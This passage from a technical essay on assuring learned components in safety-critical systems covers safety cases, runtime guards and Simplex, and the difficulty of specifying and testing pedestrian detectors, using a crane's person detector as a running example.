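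A map of this kind helps an assessor to see which properties have no evidence. Judging how strongly a technique supports a property is a separate problem, and Adelard found the lack of theory a serious obstacle to this even for small devices with conventional software. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* describes continuing research, led by the company, on proportionate ways to assure the simpler devices. Anyone making such a map for a trained network would have less to start from, because many of the usual techniques reveal little about the trained behaviour.

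### The Overarching Properties

Aviation specialists have developed a much shorter list. Instead of separate properties for timing, security and so on, they proposed three that any product should have before it flies. Michael Holloway of NASA explained them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that is wanted.
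- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The idea is that a developer who can show all three properties needs no prescribed list of activities. They are also general enough to apply to hardware, conventional software and neural networks.

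Intent requires a complete definition of what the crane's detector should do, but the developers have only a short written requirement and a large collection of images. Correctness is judged against that definition, so if the developers treat the images as the definition, a network could satisfy correctness by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones.

Innocuity may be the most awkward of the three. In conventional software, it covers things like a leftover maintenance function, which engineers can find and then delete or show to be harmless. Suppose the crane's network has learned to respond to reflective jackets, because almost everyone in the training images wore one. The defined behaviour does not require this response, which could be fatal to a visitor without a jacket. But the response is spread across the same weights that detect people, so there is no separate part for engineers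 to remove.

Arguing from properties has been tried in practice in aviation. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* reports case studies on the fail-safe system of a small drone and on an industrial-scale defence avionics platform. These trials based development and certification on specification models whose properties engineers could state formally. Their success is encouraging for conventional avionics, but it does not carry over to a component that has no specification model.

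### Incomplete lists and persuasive arguments

Any list of properties may be incomplete. The six chosen for the crane omit availability, which is on the IAEA's list. A detector that stopped the crane every few minutes could satisfy the written safety claims until operators found a way to bypass it. A case's author can easily omit such a property, and a reader who follows the argument from the top-level claim down may not notice.

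Standards have some advantage here. They draw on many systems and many past failures, so a list of techniques may guard against a problem that a particular case's author has never met. Bishop and colleagues address this by keeping the other two corners of the triangle and requiring an argument that each decomposition is valid. For the crane, the author would have to explain why these six properties amount to adequate dependability, and a reviewer could then ask about availability.

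A more damaging objection is that people write safety cases to get systems approved. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying, and treated the case as paperwork. Many of the hazards were still open when BAE Systems handed over its work.

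The Nimrod case shows that a structured argument can make a false conclusion look respectable, which should worry anyone who wants regulators to rely more on such arguments. Independent review was not sufficient protection, because QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the safety case without checking it properly. The episode does not show that checklists are better, since Haddon-Cave complained partly that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

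Assessors also find an argument harder to judge than a checklist. Under IET's *Guidance on producing an ISA plan for assessing a safety case*, independent safety assessors first understand the system and its significance for safety, then decide how rigorous to be, and then judge the argument and evidence. For the crane, an assessor would need to understand both neural networks and lifting operations. ONR reports that the nuclear sector has few people with the skills to judge AI products from contractors. Its sandbox project took seven months, involved several regulators and nuclear operators, and produced only fragments of mock cases. Some of that time went on organising the project, but a regulator could not give every application this much attention.

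Checklists are easier to mark because the assessor has fewer questions to answer, but that is an advantage only if the omitted questions do not matter.

### The reply of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to make weak arguments harder to hide. Stroud describes its aim as "indefeasible" confidence, meaning no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision. The method has authors use the five building blocks, state the conditions under which each step is valid and close any gaps in the reasoning. It also adds "theories", reusable arguments that explain why a particular assurance technique supports a particular kind of claim. Theories would supply the missing connections between techniques and properties, but those connections still have to be worked out.

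Authors must also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as when the crane's network misses a kneeling worker during a trial. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the evidence and the claim. If the test images came from the same videos as the training images, a high score is poor evidence of accuracy, even if the network is accurate. Each defeater can have its own supporting argument and evidence, and the author has to answer it or change the case. Authors can also build a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

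The method also tests whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. Let C be the claim that the crane's detector is reliable enough, and E the result of a test. One way to measure the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

the probability of getting this result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio near 1 means that the test has hardly helped, however good the result looks.

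Suppose the detector scores well on images taken from its training videos. A reliable detector might do this 95% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time, so the result is only about 1.2 times as likely with a reliable detector. In a fresh trial in the yard, with bad weather and people in unusual positions, a reliable detector might succeed 90% of the time and an unreliable one 10%, a ratio of 9. An assessor who began with even odds would be about 54% confident that the detector is reliable after the first result alone, and 90% confident after the second alone. These figures are invented, and real ones would be difficult to obtain because someone has to judge how well an unreliable detector would do. But comparing the two cases shows that the first test provides almost no evidence of reliability, which the assessor could not tell from its score.

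Assurance 2.0 answers much of the Nimrod objection because it treats an open hazard as an unanswered defeater, and the author cannot properly claim that the case is complete while one remains. A sceptical reader also knows to look at the defeaters. But someone who already believes the aircraft is safe can still accept a weak answer to a defeater, or never think of the important one.

Indefeasibility is also a very demanding standard for a learned component, because it will always be credible that someone will appear in the yard in a way the network handles badly. More testing reduces this doubt but does not remove it. The author can instead weaken the claim until the doubt no longer matters. For example, the author could claim that the detector will fail on no more than one approach in ten, and rely on fences and the crane's operator for the rest of the protection.

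Independent checks are still necessary with this method. Bishop and colleagues compare an unreviewed safety case to a scientific result without peer review, and say they would believe neither. An author looking for defeaters will probably think first of the ones they can already rebut. An outside team could go into the yard on a wet evening, crouch beside a yellow container and see whether the crane stops.

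## The case for assuring the system around the learned component

If the outside team crouches beside the yellow container and the crane does not stop, the site could collect more images of crouching people and retrain the network, but nobody would know what the new network misses. It could instead leave the network unchanged and add a laser scanner that stops the crane when anything comes too close. Proponents of a third view in the dispute favour the scanner. They argue that no evidence now obtainable about a learned component justifies high confidence in it, so the safety claim should rest on conventional parts around it.

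*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the fullest argument for assuring the system around the learned component. It contrasts this dependability perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, where the aim is to assure the learned component itself through careful training, restriction and analysis. The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and a safety case's position on it depends on how much credit the case takes for the learned component, with none taken at the dependability end.

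Bloomfield led Adelard's 2021 report, so the pair's agreement with it is not independent support. But engineers used similar methods before them for off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin, and the F3269 guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses the approach.

### The argument and its premises

The argument is that high confidence in a critical system requires understanding its design, and that nobody can understand a learned component in this way, so the system should depend on assured guards. A guard, or monitor, is a simpler component that checks or limits the learned component's output and can override it.

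An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in 10⁹ hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is about even. Testing alone would therefore take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years, to support the airliner's figure. Engineers avoid this by examining the design until they are confident that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that someone who is 95% confident of this can expect another 10n hours without failure after n hours of successful testing.

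The premise is weaker for less demanding targets. About 46,000 failure-free demands would support ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that direct testing might seem feasible for figures such as 10⁻³, but reply that the tests must still match real operating conditions and that engineers have to analyse the system to show that its future behaviour will resemble its past. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but it does not show that a modest claim requires the near-complete understanding needed for a claim about an airliner.

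The second premise is hard to dispute for a large network that interprets images. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far from sufficient for assurance. Formal proof is possible for some networks, mostly small ones.

Engineers can also get strong assurance without understanding the weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes aviation systems in which a network stores a compressed version of a large data set, and a conventional lookup table stores the inputs on which the network is known to be wrong. A larger table can make a poor network as safe as a good one. This works when engineers can check the network on every input, which they could never do for images of a yard.

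Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if somebody can build a guard that recognises danger without relying on the network and has a safe way to respond. Where this is possible, the approach is attractive because engineers can state a property such as "The crane stops if anything comes within four metres" and apply ONR's two legs to the scanner's software as they would to any other conventional program.

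The guard can create new hazards, for example when an emergency stop sets a heavy load swinging, and it protects only against the hazards its designers thought of. The safety case therefore has to cover the guard and its response as well as the network, and explain how they work together.

### What a guard watches and what it does

Some learned components need no error detection. Adelard gives the example of a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate. If every permitted setting is safe, the network's output does not affect safety. But a random number generator would be just as safe behind the same limit, so the operator still has to show that the network is worth having.

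Most systems need a way to catch dangerous outputs. Adelard's 2026 guard architecture uses three types of monitor, shown here with examples from the crane yard.

| Monitor | What it watches | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The component's inputs and surroundings | A light meter prevents automatic operation after dark | Many unsuitable conditions are harder to define than darkness |
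| Health | The component's internal state | A program looks for unusual activity in the network | The monitor usually depends on the network it is checking |
| Behaviour | The component's outputs and their effects | The laser scanner detects an object near a moving load | Someone has to define the boundary of safe behaviour |

An environment monitor can easily measure light, but it is much harder to detect whether an image differs in some important way from the training data. A monitor that does this must itself be based on the training data, so it shares many of the network's problems. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors. It may be easier to change the surroundings, for example by installing floodlights.

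Health monitors have a similar weakness. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes "watchdogs" that use a neural controller's internal activity to predict how well it will perform. Engineers fit the watchdog's statistical model to simulations before flight. A watchdog could give a useful early warning, but Adelard says nobody should treat a network's confidence value as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

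When a monitor detects a problem, something else has to take control, usually through an arrangement called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that determines whether a high-performance controller may run the system or a simple safe controller should take over. Engineers must design the switching rule for each application. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so the crane's safe controller can be a brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it fundamental to Simplex that the safe controller does not have to do the learned component's job.

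A crane's guard needs only a brake, because a stationary crane is usually safe. A reactor's safe state is shutdown, although completing a shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its guard needs a safe manoeuvre. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also list milder responses, such as correcting the course or reducing speed. If none of these responses is adequate, Adelard expects the system to hand control to a person, since a conventional system is unlikely to be capable of the learned component's work.

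The guard's boundary must also let the system do useful work. In the earlier calculation, the load and a person walking towards it moved 3.15 metres closer together while the crane braked. If the scanner takes 0.2 seconds to respond, they close another 0.52 metres, so the scanner must act when the person is about 3.7 metres away. A shorter distance would be unsafe, and a longer one would cause more needless stops because the scanner cannot distinguish a person from a stack of pallets.

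These stops could easily outnumber the useful ones. Suppose the crane makes 200 lifts a day, a person comes near the load on two of them, and the network misses one person in a hundred. The scanner is then needed about once every 50 days. If it also stops one lift in fifty needlessly, it causes four such stops a day, or 200 for every time it protects someone.

### What the guard adds to the numbers

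A guarded system fails when the component does something unsafe and the guard does not prevent it:

P(system fails) = P(component unsafe) × P(guard misses, given that the component is unsafe)

Suppose people approach the load 100,000 times. If the network is unsafe on 1 approach in 100, that makes 1,000 unsafe approaches. A guard that misses 1 in 100 of these leaves 10 failures, so the system fails on 1 approach in 10,000.

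If the guard uses the same camera as the network, glare that hides a person from the network may also hide that person from the guard. The guard might then miss 30 in 100 of the network's unsafe outputs. That would leave 300 failures, or 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times as many.

Testing the guard by itself might not reveal the difference, because it could miss 1,000 people over the 100,000 approaches and score 99% with either the separate sensor or the shared camera. Only 10 of its misses coincide with the network's when it uses the separate sensor, compared with 300 when it shares the camera. The site therefore needs to know how the guard performs on the approaches that the network gets wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guard a different type of input, which favors a laser scanner, although heavy rain could still affect both the scanner and the camera.

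The calculation also shows that the argument still depends on the network. The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that the network is safe on 99 approaches in 100, which requires evidence. A safety case that gives the network no credit has to assume that it is unsafe on every approach, so the system fails as often as its guard, on 1 approach in 100. Claiming 1 in 10,000 on this basis would require the guard alone to reach ONR's limit.

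### Trials on a fighter jet and a simulated car

In September 2024, a guard called Guardrails flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights. The guard had to keep the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force while a human pilot tried to break them.

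The guard works by predicting what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Let h(x) be the aircraft's margin from the nearest limit when it is in state x, with a negative value meaning that it has broken the limit. Let φ(t, x) be the state it would reach t seconds into the turn. The guard finds the smallest margin along the way,

m(x) = min h(φ(t, x)), for t from 0 to T,

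and also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn by time T. If both results are satisfactory, there is still a safe way out. As the aircraft gets closer to losing it, the guard mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, up to complete control.

The guard passed every test point. In the altitude test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. The g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the guard's model represented. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the guard intervened near the floor earlier than it needed to.

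These results show that a guard of this kind can work on a real aircraft, but they give little evidence about how often it would fail. Even if the test points had been a random sample, a guard that failed one time in five would have had about a 4% chance of passing all fourteen. The first author runs a company that develops this technology.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested guards on a learned driving system in a simulator. They made the learned driver miss obstacles by recording its actions on an empty road and replaying them with a parked obstacle in place. The guard used lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a conventional detection algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The researchers used this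 rule to calculate the highest speed at which the guard could guarantee to stop the car in time.

They compared a strict guard, which braked for any nearby obstacle, with a refined one that used the learned system's estimate of the lanes to judge which obstacles mattered. They ran each setting ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
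| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With strict guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With refined guard | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The strict guard prevented every collision but made the car almost useless near a harmless obstacle. The refined guard recovered much of the lost performance by relying on part of the learned system. Bansal and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the protection against missed obstacles if the lane estimate is correct. But the same network produces the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so a bad image could make both wrong, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are not moving towards the car.

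In both trials, the testers supplied the unsafe behaviour through a pilot's commands or a replayed recording. This is a fair test of whether a guard can intervene in time. It does not measure how often the guard would miss a learned component's own mistakes, and the arithmetic depends on that figure.

### When the guard has to see

The F-16's guard needed only the aircraft's own position and motion, which conventional instruments can measure. A car's guard also needs the positions of pedestrians. If it takes these from the learned system it is checking, it will approve a dangerous action whenever that system has missed a pedestrian.

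An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, more than five seconds after first detecting her. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how the car's software repeatedly reclassified her. The radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" before switching to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. As a result, the car never worked out her path. A guard that braked for any solid object might have done better than one that relied on the car's predicted paths, which would have given no warning of a collision.

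The simplest answer is to change the task so that the guard does not need to recognise anything, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track. This is probably best where it is practical, but it gives up much of what made the learned system attractive.

Another answer is a crude guard that uses conventional perception, such as automatic emergency braking. But the guard has to prevent many kinds of accident, and braking is not the right response to all of them. One American study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. They suggest fitting several conventional guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as radar and hard braking in heavy traffic. Engineers would then also have to assure the mechanism that recognises the conditions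 and chooses the right guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose layers, like those in a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a second learned system dedicated to safety could sit between the learned driving system and the emergency brake. If the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the brake would stop the car abruptly, but the middle layer could change lanes first. The safety claim would still depend on the brake, and the middle layer would make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. The middle layer needs its own perception, because if it shares the driving system's model of the road, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from that model.

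A more ambitious proposal, called predictive processing, has the system predict what its sensors should report next and investigate when the readings differ from the prediction. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where this might help. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A predictive system would register the disappearance as a prediction error, account for the possibility that something might be hiding the vehicle, and slow down. But if it never detected the vehicle, it may have no prediction error to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest confidence from this method, and they still want a conventional backup.

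The remaining option is a person, who can look at the yard without relying on the network. Adelard considers human approval of the main decisions the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear work. That suits a system that recommends maintenance, because an engineer has time to check the recommendation, but not the crane's detector, which has 1.1 seconds to respond. Supervisors also need some sign that something is wrong, and the detector gives none when it misses a person.

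People are also unreliable supervisors. They tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely, and good instruments do not always correct a mistaken belief. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that cabin air came from the right engine in earlier models, so they shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the left engine was faulty, but the pilots kept to their first explanation, and 47 people died.

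Software can help by warning people earlier. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that alerts test pilots to coming safety violations. Its designers calibrated it on simulated flights, so the reliability of its warnings depends on the simulation's accuracy. Adelard also suggests reversing the roles so that an operator makes the decision and a learned component raises an alert if its output differs. If the component misses something, the operator is no worse off than without it, as long as they have not come to depend on its alerts.

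## Can the required properties be written down?

A guard reduces the safety requirements on a learned component but rarely eliminates them. In the crane calculation, the network still had to be safe on 99 of every 100 approaches, and nobody can check this without deciding what the network should have done on each approach. The dispute over property-based assurance starts with this need to define correct behavior.

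The argument against property-based assurance starts from Adelard's point that anyone who could define a component's correct output for every input could probably program it without machine learning. On this argument, the components most worth learning are those for which nobody can specify the key property, giving the right answer, so a method that starts by stating properties cannot be applied to them.

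The premise has exceptions, such as the aviation networks that only compress a large lookup table. In other tasks, a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Adelard mentions planning a robot's actions to reduce the stresses on it. An engineer may not know the best plan, but can calculate the stresses any proposed plan would cause and set a limit on them.

The argument also assumes that a safety case needs the whole definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, distinguish a complete specification, which allows exactly one output for each valid input, from a partial one, which can allow several. Safety may need only a partial specification. They suggest that if a car uses its pedestrian detector only to avoid hitting things, it may be enough to tell objects from non-objects, a task engineers may be able to specify fully and program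 conventionally. The crane's laser scanner works on the same principle. But a car also needs to drive more cautiously near a pedestrian, who may step out, than near a litter bin. The argument is much harder to answer when safety depends on telling people from other objects.

### An inequality and a pedestrian

Suppose a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. It receives five numbers: the distance d to the other aircraft in feet, its bearing θ from the nose, the angle ψ between the two headings, and the two speeds. It gives a score s to each of five instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the pilot sees the one with the highest score. One safety property is that the network must never report "clear" when the other aircraft is close and approaching head-on. For all speeds, and for every input with

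1,500 ≤ d ≤ 2,000, −3° ≤ θ ≤ 3° and 175° ≤ ψ ≤ 185°,

the scores must satisfy

s(clear) < max{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

This property covers far more encounters than anyone could test, and every term in it is a number that the network receives or produces, so it is a candidate for mathematical proof. But it is only a partial specification, because a network that always turned the wrong way would satisfy it. Engineers would have to add more inequalities and could forget an important one.

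A pedestrian detector receives an image instead of five meaningful quantities, so writing down its required properties means defining "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian for driving purposes as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which excludes a child on the kerb about to run across. The white paper points out that any non-mathematical definition is ambiguous in this way, whether or not the software has learned components.

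The greater difficulty, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem, is connecting the words to the pixels. An engineer could write that anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all suitably connected, is a pedestrian. This rule identifies many pedestrians but misses one whose head is behind a van. A rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall would also include most dogs. To apply the first rule, a program has to find the legs, and there is no formula for "leg" in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a wire-frame model of the body, which a program can fit to an image and a person can inspect, but developers still have to train part of that model from examples.

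They also estimated how a missing specification affects the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can understand the component's internals. With a specification but no understanding of the internals, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. These figures count recommendations rather than the faults each method would find, but they suggest that for testing, lacking a specification is a bigger problem than not understanding the internals.

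### Substitutes for a full specification

Engineers can state other properties instead. To see what each leaves out, one can ask whether it would rule out a useless detector, such as one that always reports an empty road.

Robustness to small changes is the easiest property to write down. If f(x) is the network's output for image x, the requirement is that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within a distance ε of x. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls this a low-level property and contrasts it with what people want, a detector that finds all and only the things that should affect the car's decisions. A useless detector can be perfectly robust. If the network misses a person in x, the property even requires it to miss them in every image within ε of x. ε also has to be small, since a large enough change could remove the person from the picture.

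A second option is to state how the output should change when the input changes in a known way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

If g reflects an image left to right, g′ reflects the boxes that the detector draws around people. Moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right should not change the answer to "Is there a pedestrian?" The useless detector passes these tests too, because an empty set of boxes stays empty. Weather is harder to express in this form, since nobody has an exact function for adding snow, and enough snow would hide the pedestrian.

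Similar rules can apply over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of a detector that labels someone a cyclist and then, two frames later, a pedestrian. A consistency rule would have exposed the changing labels in the 2018 Uber crash, which the paper cites, but it would not expose a detector that labels every cyclist a car in every frame.

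Developers can also limit where the system operates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its requirements cover only people who are upright, so they do not apply to someone who has fallen in the road, even though braking may matter most in that case.

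These limits make the claims easier to support, but the car needs an environment monitor to detect when it leaves them. The National Academies warn that new kinds of objects can appear even within the limits.

Finally, developers can set requirements for the data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety cases for learned components, asks for four properties:

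- Relevance: for example, the images come from cameras mounted as they will be on the vehicle.
- Completeness: they cover every time of day and kind of lighting in which the vehicle will operate.
- Accuracy: the labels put people where they really are.
- Balance: the data contains suitable proportions of different cases.

Whether a dataset is suitable is partly a value judgement. Men aged 20 and over make up 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of those in fatal pedestrian accidents. Borg and colleagues based SMIRK's data on the fatal accident figures, then increased the share of women to reduce possible bias, which left men at 50%.

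The white paper treats the data set as part of the specification, but Salay and Czarnecki say that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification because it is incomplete. Data requirements do not rule out the useless detector either, since they restrict the data, not the trained network's behavior.

A limit on the share of pedestrians missed does rule it out. The safety case then has to explain where the limit came from.

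### From a hazard to a number

Ideally, the limit comes from the tolerable level of risk. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, derived a limit this way for a driverless freight train. They took the tolerable rate for the hazard, in which the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, to be 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the train met an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, the detector could miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000. From published performance figures, they concluded that a single learned detector could not meet the target, so they designed a system with several detection channels.

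SMIRK's numbers, by contrast, began with a hazard workshop, which identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. The top-level requirement was therefore to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. To meet it, the detector had to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar put a collision less than four seconds away. Adelard points out that a learned component is unlikely to meet any requirement containing the word "all". *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, also found that learned components sometimes receive unachievable requirements. Borg and colleagues then replaced "all" with numerical limits, including 93% accuracy within 80 metres.

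The 93% came from AMLAS, which gives it as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure was feasible and later tested the whole system, but they did not calculate the figure from a tolerable number of deaths or injuries.

The table shows the results on the data reserved for verification, with and without an extra check that rejects objects unlike those in the training data.

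| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

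The extra check reduced false detections but made the detector miss many more pedestrians, so reducing one hazard increased the other. In the last row, the written requirement allows failures in 1% of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared the results with a limit of 3%. The version with the extra check meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. A reader cannot tell how much this matters without a calculation connecting either limit to the risk of a collision.

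The evidence for the connection came from simulated driving. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from a moving car.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show what a calculation could look like. Their example is the car whose tracking software drops a stopped vehicle after nine missed detections in a row. It approaches at 40 km/h, with a learned detector that uses lidar. From physics and simulation, they found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds could be enough to cause a crash. At ten frames per second, that is five more misses, so a crash requires at least 14. The approach lasts up to 55 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle in each frame with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of a dangerous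 approach is at most

Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, which gives about one dangerous approach in 87,000. In crowded scenes the detector missed slightly fewer, 4.5%, but with only 67 test frames they had to use 11%, which gives about one in 490. Weighting the two by how often such scenes occur gives roughly one in 10,000. Most of that figure comes from the crowded scenes, so more test data might lower it without any change to the detector.

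Their final bound is a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or tenth of a second. The freight train's target is a similar number, but it is per hour. They assume that junctions are 500 metres apart with a stopped vehicle at each, so the car makes 80 approaches an hour and the bound allows a crash about every 125 hours. This is a deliberately pessimistic limit, not a prediction, but it is far too weak to show that the car is safe.

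The calculation also works backwards, from a tolerable crash rate to a limit on p. This counters the argument against property-based assurance by producing a precise requirement without defining a car in terms of pixels. The method's weak point is that misses can cluster, as they might with the crane's detector. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem for unusual cars. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognised, at least one approach in 1,000 would be dangerous, ten times what the calculation allows.

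### Deciding which outputs are wrong

An independent tester who tries the detector and counts its mistakes still has to know which outputs are wrong. For ordinary software, the tester can often determine this automatically from the specification. For learned components, Adelard expects most tests to need human judgement, either to label the input beforehand or to review the output afterwards, and considers this impractical on a large scale.

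Testers usually evaluate a pedestrian detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A common score divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as correct if it scored at least 0.5. In one image, the detector's box scored 0.3 and counted as a false detection, although braking would have been the right response. The reference box was probably too large, because it stretched down to include what seems to have been a single pixel of the pedestrian. The score measures how well the boxes match and doesn't show whether the car would do something dangerous.

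Testers can reduce the manual work in several ways. A simulator records where each pedestrian is and can detect whether the car hit one, although its images are artificial. The relations described earlier also help, because a tester can reflect an image and check that the boxes move accordingly without knowing whether the original boxes were right. Testers can also give two networks the same image and look for disagreements. This can find errors with little effort, but two networks trained on similar data may both miss the same person.

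Human labels therefore remain the main standard for real images. The people who draw them need instructions on, for example, whether to mark a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a person visible only as a reflection in a shop window. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) notes that avoiding annotators' errors requires a clear task and hence a proper specification. Nobody could write a definition of "pedestrian" for the network, but the annotators' instructions have to include one. That definition can be looser because people will interpret it.

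Even experts can interpret the same image differently. AMLAS cites a study of a medical model in which three retinal specialists first set the labels by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the agreed labels than with the majority-vote labels.

Labelling errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test set has 10,000 boxes marked as people, but 100 of them contain only shadows. A perfect detector would appear to miss 1% of people, so the test could not support a claim of one miss in 10,000. Now suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, but the annotators overlooked 100 who were partly hidden. If the detector misses 100 people, including 60 of those the annotators overlooked, the test finds 40 misses among 9,900 labelled people, or 0.4%, when the true rate is 1%.

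Testers can correct many labels by re-examining every image where the detector and the label disagree. This would remove the shadows but not reveal the 60 people whom both the annotators and the detector missed, because there is no disagreement to investigate. Finding them requires another source of information, such as a different sensor or a second team of annotators. The National Academies recommend that the verification team write its own data requirements, and say that agreement between teams working separately is an important sign that the requirements are valid. If two teams label the same images and disagree about 2% of the people, they must settle those cases before either set of labels can support a claim of one miss in 10,000.

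## Can properties be proved of a trained network?

When a property is an inequality between numbers, as in the head-on encounter between two aircraft, engineers can try to prove it for every input instead of testing a sample. This is formal verification. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

f(x) is in Y, for every x in X.

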